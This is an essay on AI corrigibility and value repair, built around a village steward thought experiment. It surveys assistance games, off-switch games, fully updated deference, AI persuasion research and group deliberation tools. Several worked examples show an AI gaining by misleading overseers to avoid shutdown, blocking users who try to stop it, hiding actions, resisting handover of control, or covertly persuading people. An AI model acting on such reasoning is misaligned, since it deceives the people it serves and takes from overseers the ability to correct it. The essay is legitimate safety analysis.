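Defenders of AI judgment can fairly reply that an AI that only asks people what to do still makes choices that affect the repair. Suppose the steward accepts that it has no right to decide and puts the matter to the community. It might ask, "How should we honor our dead, now that we know they can't hear us?" or "Sixty coins a year no longer serve their purpose. What would you like to spend them on?" Both questions are accurate enough, but they'll probably lead to different budgets. The steward also decides whether to ask the elders or everyone, and whether to ask in the week after a funeral. It even decides which discoveries are serious enough to raise, since the villagers won't want to meet about every word that turns out to be slightly wrong.

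The reply is right that every steward has some influence. But choosing the question is part of making a proposal, and the community still decides. People can object to a question, reword it, or have someone else ask it, but they can't do any of this once the steward has spent the money. They can also check a question for slant far more easily than they can check the reasoning of an AI that has already acted. This protects people less the better the AI understands them, because a steward that could predict the vote under each wording would in effect choose the budget by choosing the wording.

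## Asking living people and deferring to their answer

If the villagers are to choose, the steward has to ask them and then *defer*, which means acting on their answer in place of the steward's own. Designers could order an AI to defer, but an AI that is confident about its goal would gain by getting around the order. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that give the AI itself a reason to ask.

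### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes one such design. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same score, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. To score well, the robot has to find out what the person wants, so it has a reason to watch and ask, and the person has a reason to teach it. Researchers now call this an *assistance game*.

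In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would probably infer that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales such games up to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

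### What a veto is worth

The same four researchers then gave the robot an off switch in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot can carry out a particular action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The game is a simple model of *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or steering its overseers.

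Suppose the steward is thinking of felling an old tree beside the village well. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the villagers wanting the tree gone, in which case felling it is worth +10, and 0.4 to their hating to lose it, in which case felling it is worth −10. Felling the tree without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the steward asks and the villagers know what they want, they approve only if they want the tree gone, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The steward gains 4 by giving them a veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a faultless judge, asking is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either way.

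Real judges make mistakes. If the villagers answer wrongly at a rate e, they approve a good felling with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This is 5 at an error rate of 0.1 and 2 at 0.4, the same as acting without permission. Above 0.4, the steward does better by not asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of error, and shows that the robot's best choice always depends on just five statistics.

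The threshold of 0.4 equals the steward's own chance of being wrong. If the steward's confidence that felling is good is p, asking is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so asking is better only when the villagers' error rate e is below 1 − p. At 95 percent confidence, the steward should ask only if their error rate is below 5 percent. An AI that keeps learning may therefore stop asking, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

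Asking also takes people's time. If a village meeting takes up time worth more than 4, even faultless villagers aren't worth consulting about the tree. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that once communication carries a penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. The paper advises people who want to keep the off switch not to penalize messages.

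The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI should sometimes act alone even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code fits. All four combinations are equally likely:

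| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Her veto lowers the average because the AI knows something she doesn't. Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can safely leave the whole decision to her. Telling her only part of it can make the AI defer less than if it had told her nothing. A steward that wants a useful answer about the shrines should therefore first tell the villagers all it knows about ghosts, even if they don't want to hear it.

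### Nothing for the villagers to report

These models fit the case of the tree better than that of the shrines. In an assistance game, θ is fixed before the first move, and the person can see it. The off-switch game assumes slightly less, because the person may be unable to write down her utility function. But she still acts on it, at least roughly, and her mistakes are departures from a correct answer that already exists.

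Now suppose the steward proposes to move the sixty coins from the shrines to the living elders. The villagers used to rank budgets by how content the ancestors would be, but that ranking no longer distinguishes one budget from another. Their other values still rule out some proposals, such as throwing the coins down the well. Where those values don't decide the matter, there is no fact about whether the villagers "really" want the new budget, so it makes no sense to give that a probability of 0.6 or to estimate how often they answer wrongly. Considering more possible goals, even 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, doesn't help if the person doesn't have one of them yet.

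A designer could stipulate that whatever the villagers answer is right. Their error rate would then be zero by definition, and asking would always be worthwhile. But an answer the steward had talked them into would also count as right, so the steward would do best by steering them toward whatever was easiest to provide. Demski treats this as a hard form of *wireheading*, the corruption of a goal's feedback. The AI changes people's values to make them easier to satisfy, rather than tampering with its own reward.

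A designer could also treat each villager as having several utility functions, one for every plausible repair. Benavoli and colleagues analyze such people. If the new budget is worth +10 under one function and −10 under another, neither changing the budget nor leaving it alone is better under both, so the AI can't decide. This describes the villagers' situation fairly, but it leaves the coins unspent. Defining the villagers' utility as what they would want after ideal reflection might settle the choice, but then the steward would no longer be deferring to living people.

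Assistance games give an AI a good reason to ask people about values they already have, but much less reason to ask about values they still have to remake.

### Models that people trust

Demski proposes instead that an AI should pursue people's values using models that those people themselves believe track what they care about. People can care about something and still think that someone else understands it better. For example, you might trust a psychiatrist with philosophical training over yourself to judge how depressed somebody is if she had won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments, even if you couldn't follow the theory. Similarly, an AI could fight depression using a model that has no variable for depression, as long as people had good grounds to trust its estimates. Those estimates would have to follow the truth as people understand it, but they could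 differ from people's own estimates.

Asking living people and deferring to their answer works less well when the value concerns ghosts. A villager who believes in ancestral spirits has little reason to trust a model that doesn't include them, and may well prefer to ask the village medium. If the villager has stopped believing in the spirits, there is nothing left for a model to track.

Demski also suggests, more usefully here, that an AI could learn how people *endorse* handling the discovery that something they valued doesn't exist, which may differ from how they actually react. People have plenty of experience with such discoveries and have opinions about which ones were handled well. Suppose the village once believed in a spirit of the well. When the belief faded, some families stopped looking after the well, while others turned the spirit's feast into an annual cleaning day. If everyone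 now thinks the second group got it right, the steward has learned something about how the villagers want to handle the shrines. The villagers formed that judgment before the steward had any budget to propose, so it had less chance to influence them.

Precedents are of limited help, though. The well supplied water whether or not it had a spirit, but it is less obvious what the shrines supplied. Demski also leaves open how to formalize the learning of endorsed standards. And a person who distrusts their reaction to losing the ancestors may also distrust their opinion of the well.

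### People as authors of their values

The lack of a ready-made answer weakens the argument that people should be asked because they know best, but it strengthens a different argument for asking them. If the villagers already had a definite preference about the shrines, a steward that could read it from their brains might skip the meeting without getting anything wrong. Since they don't, somebody has to decide, and a steward that skips the meeting decides for them. A woman who decides what her grandfather's grave will now mean to her is settling part of what she will care about, not reporting a fact about herself. Nobody else can do this for her, just as nobody else can make her promises for her.

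Asking also helps people accept results they dislike. Political scientists call this acceptance *losers' consent*. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to strengthen it among 181 online workers. An AI interviewer asked people about their lives and their views on topics such as the minimum wage, and a visual display let users explore other participants' predicted positions alongside their experiences, including voice recordings. The researchers randomly varied who was interviewed and who saw the display, then presented every participant with decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had seen the display rated the process as more legitimate and trusted it more, but they weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed.

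These decisions didn't affect the participants' own lives, and a process can seem fairer than it is. Still, the result suggests that the steward should let the villagers hear from one another before they vote. A family that loses its shrine may accept the loss more easily after listening to a neighbor who has been nursing two parents on a share of forty coins.

### Whose value it is

The steward first has to work out whom to ask. A useful test is whether one person could carry out a repair without spoiling anyone else's. For example, if a widow who talks to her husband at his grave every Sunday no longer thinks he hears her, she can decide alone what to do, and her neighbors' opinions shouldn't count.

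The shrine festival fails this test because one household can't hold it alone. Some villagers might prefer to stay at home but still want the village to have a festival. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that standard models of preference represent such shared norms poorly. Adding up what each household wants for itself could abolish the festival by accident. All the adults should therefore decide together about the festival and the common fund, including those who never believed in ghosts, because the fund is their money too.

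A shared value can also burden some people far more than others. A whole village may hold the custom that widows stay unmarried for fear of a jealous ghost, but the custom restricts only widows. A majority shouldn't be able to keep that rule in a new form against the widows' will. Children and future villagers can't answer yet, which is a good reason to let them reopen the question later.

Some values belong to practically everyone. If a will free of all causes is incoherent, the repair could affect how courts punish people in every country. Nobody can ask all of humanity, and a poll of one company's customers is no substitute. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that because questions of value are subjective, fair collective mechanisms should determine which values an AI is aligned with, and it identifies places for public input throughout development. For free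 will, it would be better for each legislature to decide what its own courts do than for one developer to train a single repair into a model used everywhere. Countries would then have different answers, but they already punish people differently.

### The influence of the person asking

The steward's choice of topic can favor a repair, as its choice of wording can. Edelman and colleagues point out that a person could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, so anyone trying to learn her values has to select a few. Selecting them requires some theory of what values are. A steward that thinks of values as things households consume will ask each family how it would spend its share of the sixty coins, but may never ask whether the families want something to do together.

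An AI that favors one answer can go beyond framing the question and persuade people to choose that answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose one of five books. When an AI tried to persuade them to take a sponsored book, 61 percent did, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

The largest experiments on AI persuasion have been about politics. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with the weaker model remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points.

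*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed. A steward could easily work under the same limits, but it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

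Conversations with a chatbot can shift people's moral views too. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning toward rules and by 0.98 in their leaning toward consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers call this decay slight, which seems to understate it. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

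In a smaller experiment, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate misdeeds on a nine-point scale of immorality. One chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Among the 26 participants whom it pushed in both directions, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, which could explain some of the change, though the paper reports further analyses that rule this out. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no less likable and no more convincing than a neutral one. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation, but the evidence is indirect.

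*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found much weaker effects in a field experiment that gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some users, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade, and 40 percent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

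This should ease fears that a steward could slowly talk a village out of its shrines while helping with unrelated tasks such as recipes. It is much less reassuring about the consultation itself, where the shrines are the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and people who have just lost the belief that organized their morality may be even less sure of their views. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers told the AI to persuade, so an honest steward would presumably have a smaller effect. The villagers would be wise not to rely on that. They could have a different person argue for each repair and leave the steward to answer factual questions. They could also vary the order of the options, since order affects even philosophers' judgments.

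### When the people asked disagree

The villagers may disagree without any help from the steward. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the assistance game to a robot that serves many people with different wishes, and noted that the impossibility theorems of voting theory then apply. A small example shows the trouble. Suppose three equal groups rank mourning places, elder care and festivals as follows:

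| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mourning places | Elder care | Festivals |
| B | Elder care | Festivals | Mourning places |
| C | Festivals | Mourning places | Elder care |

Two of the three groups prefer mourning places to elder care, two prefer elder care to festivals, and two prefer festivals to mourning places. Whatever the village picks, a majority would rather have something else. If the village votes on two options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore decide the budget, even though the village follows the result of every vote.

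People may also answer strategically. If the steward averages their requests, a family that wants half the money for shrines does better to demand all of it. Fickinger and colleagues studied a game in which people first show their preferences through choices that affect their own payoff, and a robot then maximizes their combined payoff. To mislead the robot, people must make choices that are worse for themselves, so they have less reason to try. The steward could copy this by asking families to spend a month either tending shrines or nursing the sick before the vote. That would discourage exaggeration, but it would also favor families with time to spare.

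### Experiments in asking groups

Several research teams have built tools to help groups reach a common answer. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses one language model to draft group statements and another to predict how strongly each participant will endorse them. Participants criticize a draft, and the system revises it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiment involved 5,734 UK residents and that the revised statements incorporated the minority's criticisms. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a modest majority of participants, 56 percent, preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators.

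The same article reports an objection from a critic named Volpe that a system optimized for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas meant it, which shouldn't aim at consensus at all. The objection matters in practice for the shrines, because everyone in the village could endorse "we will honor those who came before us", and that sentence is compatible with nearly any budget. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" here means statements people accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. It adds that such a system could instead spell out where a group agrees and where it doesn't. That would probably be more useful for a repair than a unanimous sentence.

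Other tools leave disagreement visible. On the platform Pol.is, participants vote on one another's statements and the software groups people who vote alike. Another method selects a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. Proportionality works well for dividing money. If 60 percent of the villagers want shrines and 40 percent want elder care, the steward can spend 36 of the sixty coins on shrines and 24 on elder care. Proportionality helps less when a flood has ruined two shrines and the village can rebuild only one.

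Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used Pol.is to let members of the public write principles for a language model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own principles. But the public's principles were often vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) quotes "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun," neither of which would help the steward decide what to do with a shrine.

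Klingefjord and colleagues tried a different method with a representative sample of 500 Americans. They used three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant and turned the answers into "values cards", which describe what the person pays attention to when making a good choice. Participants then said which of two cards was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a network called a moral graph. Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the result was fair even if the group hadn't voted their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming those people as experts.

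This method fits value repair better than the others because it asks people to compare an old way of caring with a possible successor. A villager could say whether looking after those whom the dead loved is a wiser form of devotion than keeping up their shrines. The high approval rates show that people liked the process, but not that it found wise values. Participants also reported leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, which could mean that the interview uncovered their values or that it helped create them. It would have to do some of both for the villagers, because part of their value doesn't exist yet. The persuasion experiments are a reason to watch how the chatbot does this.

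None of these experiments asked people to repair a value that refers to nothing, and all of them included only people willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were skeptical of AI. The most devout villagers have the most to lose, and they might well stay away from a meeting called by a machine that denies their ancestors. Those who come have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this effort as the limit on all such systems and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. For the shrines, that would mean one AI asking other AIs what the villagers would say about a question they haven't yet thought through.

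## Does deference only postpone the problem?

Asking the villagers leaves the choice with them, but their answer may contain the same word that caused the trouble. If they tell the steward to honor the ancestors, the steward still has to work out what that means in a world without any, so deference may only have delayed the repair. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of deference the steward practices. Alignment researchers have thought hardest about the kind they call corrigibility.

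### What corrigibility requires

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents, which must also be corrigible.

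An AI with ordinary goals has a reason to resist being switched off, because it usually achieves less afterwards. Soares and colleagues tried giving an AI its normal goal while the button is unpressed and a reward for shutting down once somebody presses it, but the size of that reward is hard to get right. Suppose the steward's plan for the shrines is worth 10 to it, and there is a 0.5 chance that the villagers will press the button. Misleading them would lower that chance to 0.1 but also lower the plan's value to 9. If shutting down is worth c, honesty is worth 5 + 0.5c on average and misleading them is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, so the steward does better by misleading them whenever c is below 7.75. If c is above 10.25, it does better by frightening them into pressing the button, assuming that this raises the chance to 0.9 and also lowers the plan's value to 9.

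Setting c to 10, the full value of the plan, removes both temptations and makes the steward *indifferent* to the button. But an indifferent steward has no reason to spend even one coin on fixing a broken button, though the definition requires it to. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements.

The alignment researcher Max Harms, whom Wilbin interviewed in 2025, has a different strategy, which is to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Researchers used to suggest giving an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and making it corrigible as well. Harms's AI would obey the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and report anything that might be going wrong. With no other goal to pursue, it would have no reason of its own to get around them. The interview's summary calls the strategy high-risk.

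Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses the word even more broadly in a post also titled *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and helps them clarify their preferences. The last of these matters most for value repair, since the villagers' preferences are what needs clarifying.

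### Obedience, value learning and honest mistakes

A corrigible AI does more than obey. If the villagers order the steward to sell the shrine land, an obedient steward sells it, while a corrigible one would first point out that they can't get the land back. It would also tell them if a clerk's error had removed their right to cancel the sale. If ordered to, an obedient steward would even build a helper that nobody can switch off.

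*Value learning*, in which an AI works out what people want and then pursues it, also differs from corrigibility in how the AI may respond to being stopped. A steward that has concluded that the villagers want places to mourn may treat their attempt to stop it as a mistake. In the discussion under Dai (2018), *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano explained that an AI that asks which behavior is best according to the user's values may arrive at a plan that includes making sure the meddlesome user can't interfere. It should instead ask what to do given that these values are only its best guess about the user's. That question leaves room for the user to correct the guess, and the AI should recognize that blocking the user would be bad.

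Dai described an AI that someone asks to make money and that secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that this is against the person's morals. Christiano classed this as incompetence. The AI would be incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew its owner would object. By this standard, a steward that misreads the villagers and turns every shrine into a clinic can be corrigible. Corrigibility makes a bad repair easier to undo, but it doesn't improve the steward's first attempt.

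### The argument that asking settles nothing

The case against deference as an answer to value repair runs as follows:

1. The people whom the AI asks hold the same confused concept that made the repair necessary.
2. Their answer uses that concept.
3. The AI has to interpret the answer before it can act on it.
4. So either the AI's interpretation makes the repair, or nobody makes it.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives reasons to take this worry seriously. Collecting more feedback doesn't help when the meaning of a concept has changed, because people give the new feedback in the old vocabulary. For example, designers may train an assistant to get users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. If the assistant later becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would once have refused, the old approvals don't settle whether this counts as consent. Spizzirri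 adds that asking people about every decision doesn't scale, and that each new answer shows only what people chose, not what ought to be done. But the paper mainly argues against any statement of values that people can no longer revise, which is a reason to keep asking them, even if their answers are imperfect.

The villagers may no longer hold the confused concept by the time they answer. If the steward has told them everything it knows about ghosts, many of them will have stopped believing in ghosts. They may not know what to value instead, but they know that something is missing, so they can reject a proposed substitute. Free will is a harder case. Philosophers who have spent their careers on it still disagree about whether the ordinary concept is confused, so a briefing from an AI is unlikely to settle the question for everyone else.

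An answer also doesn't have to use the concept. There are 1,891 ways to divide sixty whole coins among mourning places, elder care and festivals. Eleven yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one, since they can distinguish 2¹¹, or 2,048, options, and none of the questions needs to mention an ancestor. This would settle the year's budget without repairing the value, so the steward would have to start again after the next flood. A village with one fund could go on like this for decades, but a country's courts hear too many cases to treat each one as a new question about free will.

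Every answer has to be interpreted. Even "twenty coins for the roof" leaves the steward to work out which roof. This matters more when the answer leaves more open.

### "Do what the ancestors would want"

Suppose an old man refuses to discuss coins. After hearing what the steward knows about ghosts, he says, "Do what the ancestors would want." The steward could take this to mean the wishes his dead relatives expressed while alive, which were mostly for shrines, or whatever the village medium reports. It could also ask what those relatives would have wanted if they had known they would not survive as ghosts, in which case nearly all the money might go to the living. Or the man may just be telling the steward to leave things alone.

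If the steward silently picks one of these, the argument is right, because the steward has made the repair while only appearing to follow the old man's words.

A corrigible steward would go back to him. It might say that his mother asked for a shrine by the river but also expected to live in it, and ask which matters to him. He might reply that she would never have let her sister go cold for the sake of a shrine. The steward can use that answer, which he reached by thinking about what an ancestor would want. His mother isn't a ghost, but she did exist, and he knows a good deal about her. So part of a confused concept may still refer to something, and people can use that part to repair the rest.

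He might also say, "Ask her." No interpretation of his value would then both satisfy him and fit the steward's model of the world. The steward could keep spending his family's share on the family shrine and raise the matter again next year. This would not repair the value, but it may be the decent thing to do for a man of eighty.

The argument therefore leaves out the possibility that people repair a concept while answering questions about it. It still holds against a steward that asks once and does the rest by itself. It is also somewhat stronger when the steward's follow-up questions lead people toward one reading, so it matters who else gets to ask questions.

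### An AI that has finished learning

Follow-up questions help only as long as the steward keeps asking them. An AI that asks only because it is uncertain will stop once it expects to learn nothing more from the answers, a problem Yudkowsky named "fully updated deference."

Suppose the steward thinks the villagers are equally likely to want mourning places, elder care or festivals. If it guesses now and puts all the money into one of them, the result is worth 10 if it is right and nothing otherwise, or 3.3 on average. If it hands the fund over to the villagers, who know what they want but manage money less well, the result is worth 7. Handing over the fund is better than guessing, but the steward could also keep control for a month, watch the villagers until it knows what they want, and then spend the money expertly. If the delay reduces the value by 1, the result is worth 9. A steward that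 foresees this has a reason to resist handing over the fund today, while it is still uncertain.

The AI may also be uncertain about the wrong things. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Alexander (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that must maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI would be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Similarly, designers might let the steward doubt which substitute for the ghosts the villagers prefer while leaving it certain that they want one.

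Value repair adds the difficulty that there may be nothing to learn. Yudkowsky points out that an AI which thinks no observation could reduce its remaining uncertainty will average over the possibilities and act as if its goal were fixed. Suppose the steward settles on a probability of 0.5 for mourning places, 0.3 for elder care and 0.2 for festivals, and expects no evidence to change these numbers. If each coin spent on the correct reading does the same amount of good, whichever reading that is, the steward's best choice is to spend all sixty coins on mourning places every year. It has no reason to listen to the villagers, even if they are still arguing.

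### Deference that doesn't run out

Defenders of assistance games reply that this is harmless if the true answer is among the possibilities the AI starts with. Once it has learned everything, it will know what people want, and trying to shut it down really would be a mistake. But designers who could guarantee such a starting point would have little need for an off switch. The reply is even weaker for the shrines, because there is not yet a true answer about the villagers.

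A second reply is that a good reasoner never finishes learning. If the villagers suddenly run to the off switch in terror, a steward that thought it understood them should suspect that it has missed some possibility. This is sensible, but it only covers surprises. A steward that had predicted the villagers' objections and attributed them to grief would learn nothing from hearing them.

The most promising reply is to stop basing deference on uncertainty. Christiano describes an AI that serves its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it be corrigible. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer prefers that, and it needs no new evidence about long-term goals to do so. An AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when told to, or that they don't want it to lie to them. A better model makes these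 predictions more reliable, so this kind of deference doesn't disappear as the AI learns.

Christiano also argues that such an AI would tend to become more corrigible over time. Even if its picture of the overseer's preferences is slightly wrong, it can predict that the overseer would want the picture improved, and so helps improve it. Many imperfect starting points therefore lead toward the same acceptable result. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai (2022) says this is why Christiano considers the approach safer than ambitious attempts to learn human values, in which a small error can turn the AI and its overseer into adversaries.

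This answers Yudkowsky's problem in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can train such an AI reliably. Christiano concedes that an AI that learns corrigibility from examples may lose it in new situations. Even if the training succeeds and the steward stops when the villagers tell it to, they may still not know what instructions to give it.

### Dai and Christiano on unfamiliar questions

Wei Dai and Christiano argued about whether deference only postpones the problem in 2018, in the comments on a third researcher's post. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines the valet of an aging billionaire who wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes one good. The valet could teach the billionaire to care about low overheads, animals, or his own community, and each lesson would fit his original ideas. Armstrong thinks banning threats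 and tricks achieves little if an AI could produce the same change in someone through a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation.

Christiano replied that the user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If the AI admits that it wants him to believe something, he can say that he doesn't approve of being influenced like that. To hide its purpose, the AI would have to keep lying each time he questioned it further, which would be a blatant failure of corrigibility.

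Dai answered with the example of an honest AI. It openly offers to present the arguments for and against some value, but its understanding of moral philosophy is skewed, and its clear explanations happen to be very convincing. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, and ends up with the wrong value. Dai then asked whether the AI should be corrigible to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. If it serves the earlier user, nothing pulls the AI back toward his old beliefs once it has talked him out of them. If it serves the current one, the basin moves as his beliefs change, and the AI can change them.

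Christiano would have the AI defer to the current user. He thought it should influence people's values only in the ways they want, so that they are no worse off than they would be with normal reflection. It could also avoid irreversible commitments, as careful people do. He didn't expect any AI to eliminate moral error. Dai objected that small misunderstandings could add up to large changes. People also often have little idea how they want their values to change, in which case the AI's habits determine the change.

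Dai's doubt about human judgment underlies this concern. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and Dai suspects that people also judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of situations. Suppose a powerful computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Is it wrong to switch it off? Human intuitions didn't develop in response to anything like this, and leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe choice, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Other researchers have replied that people can notice when a situation is unfamiliar and reason more carefully. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning check each other, but notes that both can err in the same direction.

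In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, Christiano also doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many of the areas where people are most uncertain. He sees this as a reason to build AI that is useful and correctable without having to know what people want in those areas.

Christiano and Dai ended up agreeing that an AI can be corrigible and still fail to protect people's values from drifting, not know how to help someone who is undecided, and be bad at moral questions. They disagreed about how urgent these problems are. Christiano thought it plausible that schooling, new kinds of work and the decline of religion had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. Dai expected nearly all human conversation to pass through AI eventually, and wanted an AI at least as competent in philosophy as in technology.

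For value repair, Dai's argument is stronger when people don't know how they want to change. The villager who asks for philosophical help can't tell the steward how it may influence her, and later experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters make this worry more concrete. Christiano's position is stronger when people can set their own pace. The village can take as long as it needs to argue about the shrines before deciding, without the steward present if necessary. How reassuring this is depends on what people lose and gain by taking longer.

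### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose the village could repair the value now, with a 0.6 chance of choosing something that people will later endorse. If it waits a year, it loses 8 through neglected shrines and unspent money, but the chance rises to 0.8. The expected cost of each course depends on how much harm a wrong repair would do:

| | If a wrong repair costs 100 | If a wrong repair costs 5 |
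|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Wait a year | 8 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 | 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 |

Waiting is worthwhile in one case but not in the other, and the two courses are equally good when the loss from a wrong repair is 40. In general, if waiting causes a loss of c and raises the chance of a good repair from p to q, it is worthwhile when (q − p) × L is greater than c, where L is the loss from a wrong repair. The villagers can use this rule without exact figures. If a mistake would cause a loss of about 100, they only have to judge whether another year would improve their chances by more than 8 percentage points. They also have to stop waiting at some point. If a second year would raise the chance only from 0.8 to 0.85, it would reduce the expected loss from a wrong repair by 5 but add a loss of 8 from the delay.

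The harm from a mistake depends heavily on whether people can undo it. Selling the shrine land might do 100 units of harm if it were a mistake. Closing the shrines but keeping the land might do only 20, including the expense of reopening them. Waiting would save 0.2 × 20, or 4, which is less than the 8 lost by waiting. So the village could sensibly close some shrines this year as a trial and put off any sale. Corrigibility is valuable here because it keeps the harm from mistakes small, which lets people act sooner.

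The weak point of the calculation is the phrase "later endorse". A persuasive steward could raise the figure to nearly 1 by spending the year persuading everyone to accept its favorite repair. The villagers should therefore count only endorsement that doesn't depend on the steward's advocacy, though such endorsement is hard to measure. Delay can also lower the chance of a good repair, for example if the last people who remember what the rites were for die in the meantime.

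### Decisions that cannot wait

Some choices can't wait a year. After the flood, the village must deal with its two ruined shrines before the next rains. A family must choose what kind of funeral to hold within a week of a death. Christiano's answer to Dai was that a hasty moral judgment risks error whether people make it alone or with an AI's help. That is true, but people can still limit the damage. The village could cover both shrines with canvas, and the family could hold the old funeral without deciding whether anyone is there to hear it.

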